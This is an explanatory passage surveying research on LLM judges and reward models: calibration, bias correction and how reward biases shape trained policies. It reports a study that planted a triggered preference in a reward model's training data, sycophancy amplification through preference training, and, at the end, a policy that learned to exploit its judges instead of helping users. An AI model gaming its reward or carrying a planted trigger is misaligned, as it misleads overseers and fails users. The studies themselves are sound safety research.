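Radharapu and colleagues compared three generalist judges with fine-tuned versions from the J1 family, at 8, 32 and 70 billion parameters. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the 8B and 70B judges from Meta's Llama assistants on 22,000 pairs of answers, none with a human preference label. For 17,000 user requests, a model produced the worse answer by responding to an altered version of the request. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse answer failed to reach the known solution. The judge wrote out its reasoning and received a reward of 1 for picking the better answer and 0 otherwise.

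J1's reward depends only on whether its verdict is correct, so high confidence neither raises the reward for a correct verdict nor lowers it for a wrong one. If training with a reward that leaves out confidence always harms calibration, J1 should be worse calibrated than the models it started from.

The comparison covers JudgeBench, RewardBench, PPE Correctness and PPE Preference. PPE Correctness has pairs with a verifiably correct answer, and PPE Preference has human votes from Chatbot Arena. The table gives expected calibration error (ECE), first for the confidence percentages the judge states and then for a linear probe, a small add-on that uses the judge's internal state to estimate the chance that the verdict is correct.

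| Test | Size | Stated, prompted | Stated, J1 | Probe, prompted | Probe, J1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 8B | 0.174 | 0.213 | 0.075 | 0.069 |
| | 32B | 0.108 | 0.105 | 0.028 | 0.039 |
| | 70B | 0.131 | 0.074 | 0.025 | 0.018 |
| PPE Preference | 8B | 0.166 | 0.188 | 0.093 | 0.066 |
| | 32B | 0.194 | 0.195 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| | 70B | 0.121 | 0.120 | 0.047 | 0.039 |
| JudgeBench | 8B | 0.188 | 0.263 | 0.119 | 0.135 |
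| | 32B | 0.107 | 0.113 | 0.059 | 0.048 |
| | 70B | 0.145 | 0.155 | 0.077 | 0.074 |
| RewardBench | 8B | 0.038 | 0.007 | 0.145 | 0.190 |
| | 32B | 0.027 | 0.043 | 0.106 | 0.128 |
| | 70B | 0.045 | 0.078 | 0.067 | 0.140 |

Only the smallest judge, the 8B, clearly fits the prediction. When judges stated their confidence as a percentage, fine-tuning made the 8B judge's calibration worse on three of the four tests, left the 32B judge's about the same, and made the 70B judge's much better on PPE Correctness but somewhat worse on RewardBench. The sizes differed more clearly when the researchers ran each judge ten times and used the majority verdict's share of the votes as its confidence. On all four tests, fine-tuning then raised the 8B judge's expected calibration error (ECE) and lowered the 70B judge's. On PPE Preference, the 8B judge's ECE rose from 0.143 to 0.310.

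Fine-tuning seems to have made the 8B judge more confident without making its confidence a better guide to when it is wrong. Its accuracy on JudgeBench was 54.9% both before and after fine-tuning, while its ECE rose by 7.5 points. If all its miscalibration was overconfidence, its average stated confidence rose from about 74% to 81%. The same calculation for the trained judge gives 79% on PPE Preference and 85% on RewardBench, where its accuracy was 60.5% and 84.4%. Its average confidence was apparently similar on all three benchmarks, and RewardBench was easy enough for its accuracy to match. An ECE of 0.007 on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a judge is less confident when it is wrong.

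J1 was trained without human preference labels, so these results show only how training on correct verdicts affects calibration. On PPE Preference, which tests how well the judges' confidence predicts human votes, fine-tuning hardly changed the stated confidence of the two larger judges.

### Repairs and how far they carry

Probes made a larger difference than fine-tuning did. Radharapu and colleagues trained each probe to minimise the Brier score on 4,000 PPE examples with known outcomes, using the judge's internal state at its last token as input. On both parts of PPE and on JudgeBench, the probe had a lower ECE than the stated percentage for every judge, fine-tuned or not. The judges' internal states evidently held much of the information about likely mistakes, even when their stated percentages did not reflect it. On RewardBench, the probes were worse than the stated percentages for all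 six judges, because the probes were too cautious on easy pairs.

A probe does not change the verdicts, so every bias in them remains. It also needs labelled outcomes, which determine what its confidence means. Half of the 4,000 examples were labelled with human votes, so on questions of taste the probe estimates the chance of agreeing with annotators, even if the annotators are biased.

Pretrained models may already have some ability to predict how their answers will be scored. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, had the pretrained Qwen3 4B answer open-ended requests and predict how GPT-5.4 would score each answer on five qualities, such as correctness. On a measure where 1 means perfect agreement with GPT-5.4's scores, the model reached 0.50 to 0.70 on three benchmarks before further training, and training on 160 examples raised this to 0.61 to 0.75.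 The researchers call this measure calibration, but it measures agreement with GPT-5.4, not how often the model is right. If GPT-5.4 favours some irrelevant feature, a model that predicts its scores well will have learned to predict that preference too.

Agnihotri and Kapoor tested whether a repaired judge stays calibrated when another model learns from it. They used a judge built by their own company, FuturixAI, by adding a trained output layer to a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. The judge estimated whether a mathematical answer was correct, and they averaged its estimates over both orders of the options before adjusting them:

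adjusted probability = σ(a × log[p / (1 − p)] + b)

The adjustment's two parameters, a and b, were fitted once, on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models. The FuturixAI judge was compared with a generalist judge that used the same Qwen model, prompt and adjustment. On 25,600 answers that a policy wrote during training, expected calibration error (ECE, where lower is better) was 0.074 for the FuturixAI judge and 0.141 for the generalist. The policy trained with the FuturixAI judge scored 1.3 points higher than the one trained with the generalist, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

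When the adjustment was applied unchanged to general knowledge, instruction following, graduate-level science and code, it lowered the FuturixAI judge's ECE but raised the generalist's in every subject. For instruction following, the generalist's ECE rose from 0.199 to 0.300. Even the better judge became overconfident on problems that the policy usually failed, giving an average probability of 28% when only 17% of the answers were correct. Refitting the two numbers on about a hundred answers from the new setting can help. For code, this reduced the FuturixAI judge's ECE from 0.142 to 0.090.

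When both are adjusted using the same 100 labels, a reward model can give better probabilities than a larger generalist judge. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 had a lower Brier score than the 27-billion-parameter generalist on all four benchmarks that Agnihotri and Kapoor used. The difference was large on RM-Bench (0.079 against 0.219) and RewardBench 2 (0.153 against 0.215), which consist of preference comparisons like those in the reward model's training. It was small on JudgeBench and PPE, where the evaluators judged whether an answer was correct. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so these results don't measure calibration alone, but they show that an evaluator trained on preferences can still give good probabilities after adjustment.

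Further training can improve the calibration of the model itself. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned preference-trained assistants on questions from a particular subject and reduced their ECE from between 14.2% and 20.1% to between 2.4% and 6.5%. Their theory implies that beyond a certain accuracy, a model can become more accurate only by losing some calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* recommends a round of imitation training after reinforcement learning to improve calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues avoid retraining by presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it, then asking the model for a confidence rating. All three methods worked on assistants answering questions, so a developer would need to check a method against labelled verdicts before using it on a judge.

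## Training and correction methods that target a known bias

Adjusting an evaluator's confidence doesn't change which answer it picks, so it can't correct a bias such as a preference for longer answers. The most direct way to correct such a bias is to train the evaluator on new pairs in which the answer with the favored trait is labeled as worse.

The annotators for the simple reward model described earlier chose the longer of two equally good answers in 60 of 100 pairs, so the model learned a bonus of 0.405 for length. If the developer adds 20 pairs in which the longer answer loses, length has 60 wins and 60 losses, and the bonus falls to ln(60/60) = 0. Adding fewer than 20 leaves some of the bias in place, and adding more reverses it. With 100 added pairs, for example, the longer answer wins 60 times in 200, and the bonus becomes a penalty, ln(60/140) = −0.85.

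### Pairs in which the cue loses

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* uses counterfactual data augmentation to correct biases in four reward models. The researchers took answer pairs from Skywork, the dataset the models had been trained on, in which neither answer showed the feature behind the bias. GPT-4o then added this feature to the rejected answer, for instance by filling it with technical terms. The new training pair still marks the original chosen answer as better than the rewritten one. The researchers made 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature and fine-tuned the reward models on them. For structure and jargon, they also mixed in 250 examples from Chatbot Arena to keep the training data closer to ordinary conversation.

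Across the five features, the models' average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often models and people chose the answer with the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

| Feature | Change in how often models chose it (points) | Change in disagreement with people (points) | 95% interval for disagreement |
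|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Nearly all of the improvement in agreement comes from vagueness and jargon, the only features for which the interval excludes zero. For flattery and structure, disagreement may have risen. Before the extra training, the models chose these two features about as often as people did or slightly less, so training on the new pairs pushed them below the human rate. Developers therefore need to compare an evaluator with people before correcting it, because training that corrects one preference can distort another.

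The researchers also trained the models on length, jargon and vagueness together, using 500 pairs for each. The models then chose the longer answer 45.2% of the time, down from 60.1%, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. For jargon, the rate fell from 47.5% to about 23%, close to the human rate of 20.9%. Average RewardBench scores fell by about 0.9%.

### Twelve cues at once

Zhou and colleagues applied the same idea to all twelve cues in JudgeBiasBench. They started with the preference pairs from the baseline runs described earlier and had GPT-4o write additional wrong answers to the same questions. Each was plausible, contained a subtle error and displayed a cue, such as a confident tone or an impressive citation. For cues outside the answers, such as the order in which they appeared, the researchers edited the judging prompt instead. GPT-4o then checked that the chosen answer was still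 the best, removing 11.9% of the new examples. Two doctoral students examined 100 of the remaining examples and found the intended cue in 87 and the original quality ranking intact in 96.

The generative judge went through the same two stages as in its baseline run, imitation of GPT-4o's reasoning (here on 100 examples of each cue) and then reinforcement learning. The reward model learned from a contrastive loss, which compares the chosen answer with all the rejected ones at once:

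loss = −log [e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + e^(s⁻/τ) + Σ e^(cᵢ/τ))]

Here s⁺ is the score of the chosen answer, s⁻ that of the ordinary rejected answer, and each cᵢ that of a rejected answer with a cue. The constant τ, set to 0.5, determines how strongly differences in score affect the loss. With a single rejected answer and τ = 1, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry loss.

The table compares evaluators built on Qwen2.5 7B. The first two reward models used a hinge loss, which requires the chosen answer to score higher than the rejected answer by a fixed margin, and the third used the contrastive loss.

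| Evaluator and training data | Bias sensitivity rate | Accuracy before cues | Accuracy after cues | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative judge, ordinary pairs | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% | 53.4% |
| Generative judge, cue pairs added | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% | 49.7% |
| Reward model, ordinary pairs | 33.3% | 77.0% | 56.9% | 60.9% |
| Reward model, cue pairs added | 14.4% | 75.9% | 77.7% | 63.1% |
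| Reward model, cue pairs and contrastive loss | 12.2% | 75.5% | 80.5% | 58.3% |

Training on the cue pairs cut sensitivity by half or more but lowered accuracy on the original pairs by 1.0 to 1.5 points. JudgeBench accuracy fell for two of the three evaluators, by up to 3.7 points. When Zhou and colleagues raised the generative judge's share of cue pairs from one for every four ordinary pairs to equal numbers, sensitivity rose slightly to 11.9%, and agreement with the labels on RMB, another preference benchmark, fell from 60.7% to 53.2%.

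The accuracy columns also suggest that the training overcorrected. An evaluator that ignored the cues would be about equally accurate with and without them, but the contrastive reward model scored 5 points higher with them. JudgeBiasBench always puts its style cues in the worse answer, so an evaluator can do well by treating a confident tone as a sign of a bad answer. The filtering described earlier may also have made the edited pairs easier. Tests with the cue in the better answer would distinguish these explanations.

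### More preferences or different ones

These runs separate the effect of more preference training from the effect of what the pairs contain. Ordinary pairs made the Qwen reward model more sensitive to the cues than the prompted judge it started from. Adding the cue pairs, with the same hinge loss, made it less sensitive than that judge. Adding OffsetBias, which does not target each cue separately, lowered the rate only from 33.3% to 29.6%. The training and test cues were of the same twelve types, so the experiment does not show that the evaluator would resist other types of cue.

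Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, made a similar comparison for a different bias, the tendency of reward models to overrate answers from certain language models. They used Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, which summarise human votes and predict how often one model should beat another:

P(O beats R) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Elo_R − Elo_O)/400))

If human votes place the overrated model O 100 points below the reference model R, O should win 36% of the time. Zhu and colleagues collected both models' answers to 20,000 instructions and had a reward model score them. They shifted all of O's scores by one constant, chosen so that O's average predicted win rate matched the rate from the human votes. Using the shifted scores, they labelled one answer in each pair as chosen and trained the reward model on those pairs. For comparison, they trained another copy on pairs labelled with the original scores.

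A Skywork reward model's accuracy on the chat questions of RM-Bench was 68.7% at the start, 68.9% after training on the uncorrected pairs and 73.9% after training on the corrected ones. The corresponding figures for a reward model that had shown little of this bias were 60.0%, 58.5% and 60.2%. The uncorrected labels were the reward model's own judgments, so it could hardly have learned anything new from them. The comparison therefore gives little evidence of what 20,000 fresh human labels would have done.

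The two studies suggest that preference data reduces a bias when it includes enough cases in which the cue favors the worse answer. More data with the original mixture gives a more precise estimate of the same flawed preference. The source of the labels matters less here, since Zhu and colleagues' correction also came from human votes, in the form of overall win rates.

### Removing a direction inside a reward model

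A developer can also correct a finished reward model without retraining it. *One Bias After Another* does this by editing the model's final internal state, the list of numbers from which the last layer computes the score. The researchers collected these states for two sets of texts that differed in one feature, such as answers with and without the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p that represents the feature. They then removed that direction from the state h of every new answer:

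h_new = h − α(p · h)p

The product p · h measures how much of the feature the answer shows, and α sets how much of it to remove. If the last layer is linear, with weights w, the edit changes the score by −α(p · h)(w · p). The edit therefore acts as an adjustable penalty or bonus for the feature, and it can succeed only if p captures little else that the score should depend on.

The edit worked well for expressions of uncertainty. Before it, the five reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was the hedged one. The edit reduced this penalty, and the models still preferred direct answers on questions they could answer correctly. Removing a length direction also helped when a reward model had to pick the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems, though the average rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. On RewardBench 2, average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after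 the edits for length or position and did not change after the edit for uncertainty.

The right correction strength varies by model. In one test, the researchers labelled correct answers as having low, medium or high confidence, then measured how well each reward model's preference for the high-confidence label correlated with its ability to answer the question correctly. Fully removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for the Qwen version of Skywork-Reward-V2 but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Llama version. At half strength, the Llama version's correlation stayed at 0.35.

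The method failed for agreement with the user. The researchers could not make the reward models agree less with wrong suggestions without also making them agree less with correct ones or causing other harm. On questions that one of the models could answer by itself, it favoured the user's suggestion 99.6% of the time when the suggestion was right and 58.3% of the time when it was wrong. The two kinds of agreement are hard to separate because a single direction covers both, and telling them apart requires knowing the correct answer.

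### When the cue carries information

Length raises a similar problem, because longer answers often contain more of what the user needs. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* trains a second, small network to predict a feature, such as which answer is longer, from the reward model's internal states. It trains the reward model to predict preferences while making that feature harder for the second network to predict. This can remove complicated patterns that removing a single direction would miss, but it may also discard information about length that is relevant to quality.

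In the earlier invented example, a model that could not recognise quality learned a bonus of 1.10 for length. Label bias accounted for 0.405 of this, and the other 0.69 reflected the better content of longer answers. If a developer balances the data so that long and short answers win equally often, the model loses both parts of the bonus. It then gives the longer of two ordinary answers a 50% chance of winning, although annotators without the length bias would choose it 67% of the time.

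*One Bias After Another* found signs of this overcorrection in real reward models. The researchers used school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a padded version of the correct answer. The padded versions averaged 477 words, compared with 171 for the unpadded ones. Several newer reward models, whose developers had curated the training data against a preference for length, chose the correct answer over the wrong one less often when the correct answer was padded, while an older model chose it more often. Removing the length direction narrowed the gap in both cases.

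Padding doesn't change whether a mathematical solution is correct, so an evaluator shouldn't reward it. To decide how much of the length bonus to keep for an open-ended question, a developer would need human judgments of both padded answers and answers that are longer because they say more.

### Moving the bias somewhere else

A correction can also reduce the bias it targets but make another worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that this is a general risk when a policy learns from the corrected reward. Suppose the reward favours both long answers and confident ones. With a length penalty added, removing hedges is rewarded both for shortening the answer and for making it more confident. The length bias shrinks, but training pushes the policy harder towards confidence.

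The argument holds only if the reward contains at least two related faulty cues and the training process searches for high-scoring answers. It therefore does not apply to an evaluator that only ranks finished answers. Developers may miss the problem because they usually test a corrected evaluator on a fixed set of answers, while the policy will produce different ones.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that such a test cannot certify a correction. They construct four cases that share a reward model, correction and test set but start from different policies. All test-set scores are identical across the four cases, even if the tester knows the true quality of each answer. Yet training produces a clean success in one case, an improvement with a new bias in another, a substitution that does not improve quality in a third, and an overcorrection in the fourth. The proof does not show how common these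 cases are. A second theorem shows that comparing the policies trained with and without the correction distinguishes the outcomes if the tester measures true quality and every other cue of concern.

For a practical test, they trained Llama 3.2 3B with the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They ran each setting four times.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
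|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open factual questions) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change, and sycophancy showed no statistically significant change. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change.

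This is good evidence that a length penalty can do harm elsewhere, but weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism. Shorter answers may have left out useful reasoning, which would lower accuracy without any shift towards confidence. The penalty was also severe. In JudgeBiasBench, the same reward model scored better answers about 9 points above worse ones on average, and the penalty for 100 extra tokens was nearly that large. A smaller correction, estimated from the actual bias, might do less harm.

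Lamparth and colleagues also tested a published method that estimates how a reward model's scores rise with length and subtracts the trend. Across all questions, it cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But a policy's answers are judged against other answers to the same question, and in those comparisons the method left four newer reward models favouring shorter answers. For three of the four, the correlation with length was larger in absolute size than before the correction. In the same test, the method from *One Bias After Another*, which shares three authors with this study, improved results for four of five reward models.

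Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough to rule out substitution. Five showed a loss of quality in at least one setting, although two of these showed it only in Lamparth and colleagues' own tests. Twelve reported better policies but did not track a stated set of other biases, and the remaining 13 did not measure the quality of a trained policy.

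### Rewards built from a rubric

Another approach is to limit what the evaluator can learn from its labels. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, turned the written principles that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models into a rubric of 329 behaviours, such as overstating certainty, and used 89 of them in their experiments. A language model scores each answer on every behaviour, and the reward is a weighted sum:

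r(x, y) = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈₉s₈₉

The weights are fitted to preference rankings, which in this case came from a language model following the same principles. Each weight belongs to a named behaviour, so a developer can see what the rankings reward. For Gemma 3 12B, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, although the principles discourage it. Gaebler and colleagues replaced that weight with a penalty, chose the answers that scored highest under the new reward and fine-tuned the model on them. After this training, the model's ratings of poems and mathematical solutions depended much less on whether the user had said they liked the work. This dependence also fell for written arguments, which were not in the training data, and in two other models.

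A sign constraint makes this correction automatic. The labels determine how much each behaviour matters, but desirable behaviours must have weights of zero or more and undesirable ones zero or less. Sycophantic labels can then reduce the penalty on sycophancy to zero but cannot turn it into a reward. Models trained with the constrained reward behaved much like those in the main experiments.

The rubric also blocked a bias that Gaebler and colleagues put into the preference labels. In a job recommendation task, they changed a growing share of the labels to favour gender stereotypes. Policies trained with ordinary reward models gave more stereotypical recommendations as the share increased, while those trained with rubric rewards changed little, even without sign constraints. The rubric measures whether an answer treats men and women differently but not which group benefits, so the reward had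 almost no way to represent the stereotype.

The rubric provides this protection by leaving information out, so it will just as easily miss legitimate reasons for a preference. The language model that scores each behaviour is a generalist judge and may have its own biases, such as giving confident answers higher marks for accuracy. Gaebler and colleagues also selected answers from a fixed pool instead of letting a policy search for high scores, so the experiments do not test whether substitution would occur.

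### Reading a judge's internal signals

A judge may contain information about the better answer that its verdict doesn't reflect. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) trained probes on the internal states of 50 generalist judges without changing the judges' weights. These probes are like those described earlier, but they predict which answer people prefer instead of whether a verdict is right. The table gives average agreement with the human labels on five of their eight tests, along with the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the answers' lengths.

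| Test | Length alone | Judge's verdict, averaged over both orders | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 68.4% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar, adversarial pairs | 80% | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 54.5% | 54.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 58.2% | 55.5% |

The probe helped most where length alone predicted the labels, so part of its advantage came from learning whether longer or shorter answers were usually labeled better on that test. To measure this, Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length, position and other surface features before training the probe. Its accuracy on the adversarial LLMBar pairs fell from 84.6% to 68.6%, still well above the 45.6% accuracy of the judges' verdicts. The judges therefore held some usable information about quality that polish had overridden in their verdicts. But a probe learns from labels, so it can also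 learn any bias in them.

Removing the length direction from the judges eliminated their preference for longer answers but did not improve their agreement with people. At least for these judges, reducing a bias was not enough to improve their judgments.

Probes need far less training than a full evaluator, but they are not always more accurate. A probe on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, trained on 3,349 human labels, was right on 75.3% of test pairs. The same model was right on 70.0% when prompted and 65.9% after all its weights were fine-tuned on the same labels. Most of the drop in accuracy from fine-tuning was on safety questions, and the researchers had not tuned the training settings. In a separate comparison, LoRA fine-tuning raised average accuracy from 55.0% to 72.4%, while the probe reached 63.4%.

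## What each evaluator's errors do when it supplies the training reward

An evaluator's slight preference for long answers may barely affect a leaderboard, but in a training reward it can lead the policy to write longer answers to every question.

### From a small bonus to a fixed habit

When training combines a reward with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy (the model as it was before this stage of training), the ideal result has an exact form:

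π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(β × r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the reference policy gives answer y to question x, r(x, y) is the reward, and Z(x) rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. β is the strength of optimisation. It is the inverse of the penalty strength, which earlier formulas also called β, so a larger β here means a weaker penalty. Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z(x) and leaves a rule for the odds:

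new odds = old odds × e^(β × difference in reward)

In the earlier example, annotators chose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, and the reward model learned a bonus of 0.405 for length. If the reference policy is equally likely to write either answer, training has this effect:

| β | Odds of the longer answer | Share of longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 1 to 1 | 50% |
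| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 10 | 58 to 1 | 98% |

At β = 1, the policy writes the longer answer exactly as often as the annotators chose it. At β = 10, it almost never writes the shorter one, which the annotators preferred 40% of the time. Developers may use an even higher β. In training runs for RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues used a penalty of 0.05, which corresponds to β = 20. With the bonus from the example, the ideal odds of writing the longer answer would then exceed 3,000 to 1.

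The same rule amplifies real differences in quality, which is the purpose of the training. It does harm when a bias outweighs a difference in quality. In the earlier example, annotators would choose the slightly better short answer 58% of the time if both answers were the same length. The length bias gives the longer answer a net advantage of 0.083, so at β = 10 the ideal policy writes the longer, worse answer 70% of the time.

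A developer can also use a reward without further training, by having the reference policy write several answers and keeping the one with the highest score (best-of-N sampling). Among equally good answers, any length bonus, however small, ranks the longer ones first. With four such answers, each equally likely to be long or short, the developer keeps a long one 94% of the time.

Actual training may stop well short of the ideal policy. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, who use the same formula to trace how a shift in annotators' state affects the policy, point out that the real change depends on the model's capacity, the training procedure and how the reward varies across answers. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) planted a preference in a reward model's training data, so that the model favoured a certain kind of answer when a trigger document was present. The reward model's bias measured 0.48 on one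 dataset and 0.53 on another, while the trained policy's measured about 0.08 and 0.12. The first measure is a gap in scores and the second is a shift in the policy's answers. These need not share a scale, so the ratio of roughly a fifth is only a rough guide. The result still shows that a strong bias in the reward need not produce an equally strong bias in the policy.

### From agreeable labels to an agreeable policy

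In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia work out when annotators' taste for agreement makes a policy more sycophantic. They consider questions in which the user holds a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that endorse the belief and those that correct it. If the reference policy endorses it with probability p, ideal training changes that probability by:

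change in agreement = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z(x)

Here m₁ is the average of e^(β × r) over the reference policy's endorsing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. Agreement rises whenever m₁ is larger than m₀.

Suppose the reference policy endorses a false belief 20% of the time, and every endorsing answer scores 0.405 higher than every correcting one. At β = 10, the trained policy endorses the belief 94% of the time. The factor p(1 − p) limits the damage when the reference policy rarely endorses the belief. If it does so only 0.1% of the time, the same training raises that rate to about 5.5%.

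Under weak optimisation, the direction of the change depends only on which group has the higher average reward. Stronger optimisation gives more weight to the few highest scores. Suppose all correcting answers score 1, while endorsing answers score 0 except for one in a hundred that scores 2. Correcting answers have a much higher average score, and at β = 1 training reduces agreement. At β = 10, the rare high scorers make m₁ about 220 times as large as m₀, so training increases agreement, the opposite of what a developer would predict from the average scores alone.

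Shapira and his co-authors then trace the reward back to the labels. For each pair of an endorsing and a correcting answer, let P be the probability that annotators prefer the endorsing one. The relevant measure of label bias is the average log-odds:

B = average of ln[P / (1 − P)]

If the reward model can reproduce the annotators' preferences exactly, endorsing answers have the higher average reward if and only if B is positive, and even weak optimisation then increases agreement. B can be negative even when annotators prefer agreement in most pairs, because a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. For example, if annotators choose the endorsing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the falsehood is obvious, the log-odds are +0.405 in each of the nine pairs and −4.595 in the tenth. They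 average about −0.09, so weak optimisation reduces agreement.

The theorems assume unlimited data, unlimited model size and perfect optimisation. A weaker version allows the reward model to fit the preferences imperfectly, but B must then exceed a margin that grows with the error.

To see how often real rewards favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models trained on preferences. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, and on these, best-of-N sampling made the policy more sycophantic as N grew. On the rest, it made the policy less sycophantic. The test does not show whether human labels caused the higher scores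 for endorsing answers, because the researchers did not measure B in the reward models' training data.

They also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person asking the question also labels the answers, since that person may share the mistake. With independent annotators, the labels would not depend on whether the asker is mistaken. The conjecture is untested, but it matters for products that learn from their users' ratings.

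Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of every answer that endorses a false belief:

λ(x) = max{0, (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)}

In the example with 20% agreement, the penalty is 0.405, which cancels the bonus and returns the policy to 20%. Among policies that agree no more often than the reference policy, this one is closest to what uncorrected training would have produced, so it preserves as much of the rest of the training as possible. The penalty does not remove sycophancy the reference policy already had.

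The penalty requires a detector that recognises both a user's false belief and an endorsement of it, but users often only imply their beliefs. The policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, or shift towards a different bias, as happened with the length penalty described earlier. The paper cites an experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling, but it does not test its own penalty in training.

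### A prompted judge against a reward model

*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of evaluator as sources of training labels. The reward model was a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model built on Gemma 2. It scored 94.3 on RewardBench, the highest of any reward model at the time. The generalist judge, Llama 3.1 70B with a short prompt asking for a rating from 0 to 9, scored 84.0.

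Each evaluator scored four answers to every question, and the researchers turned the scores into pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They then used direct preference optimization to train a separate copy of the same 8-billion-parameter model on each evaluator's pairs. The copy trained on the generalist judge's pairs did better on all six benchmarks, by 1.4 points on average, even though that judge had scored 10 points lower on RewardBench.

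He and colleagues suggest that a model that writes its score as text captures overall quality better. The generalist judge's size could also explain the result, since it was more than twice as large as the reward model. Some of the benchmarks, including MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, also use generalist judges as graders, and these may favor the same kinds of answers as the training judge. Such shared preferences can't explain the whole result, because the same copy also won on LiveBench, which scores answers against known solutions. The experiment is also weak evidence against human labels, since people had labelled only about 9% of the Skywork data.

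The wording of the prompt had a larger effect than the choice of evaluator. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge throughout, trained models averaged 43.5 points when the judge scored one answer at a time with the short prompt. Scoring two answers together gave 41.5, and adding detailed guidelines and explanations lowered this to 40.3. The untrained model scored 34.0. He and colleagues also averaged five runs of the judge, a standard way to reduce noise, but the results were 1.9 points worse than with a single run without randomness.

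*Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025) reports a similar advantage for a prompted judge in reinforcement learning. The judge gave each piece of writing a reward of 0 or 1 and generally produced better policies than a reward model did, even though the reward model scored on a finer scale. The researchers did not change the judge's weights, but they used data to refine its prompt, setting the judge against a model that generated difficult examples. A typical generalist judge does not get this much optimization.

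### Judges that reason before they score

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied how well different judges work as rewards in reinforcement learning, using OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in place of human judgment. That model scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to predict the scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. Most of the reasoning judges had learned to reason by imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning.

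Each judge then supplied the reward for up to 1,200 training steps, usually for three policies. At intervals, gpt-oss-120b scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new questions. The table shows these results alongside each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b before policy training, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement.

| Fine-tuned judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b late in training |
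|---|---|---|
| 14B, immediate score | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, immediate score, given a rubric for each question | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned by imitation | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning learned by imitation | 89.3 | High |

Agreement on a fixed set of answers did not predict the outcome of training. The 14B judge with a rubric agreed most with gpt-oss-120b, yet the policies it trained ended up with high scores from it and low scores from gpt-oss-120b. Larger judges delayed this decline but did not prevent it. A penalty for moving away from the reference policy also failed to prevent it at any of the four strengths tested.

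The high scores in the last two rows were misleading. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers from a Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found that it had learned to exploit the judges instead of helping the user. Rewriting gpt-oss-120b's grading prompt did not solve the problem. The policy also scored 89.6% on the creative writing part of a newer version of Arena-Hard, which GPT-4.1 grades. That put it above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and just below OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. The policies built on Qwen models did not do as well there.

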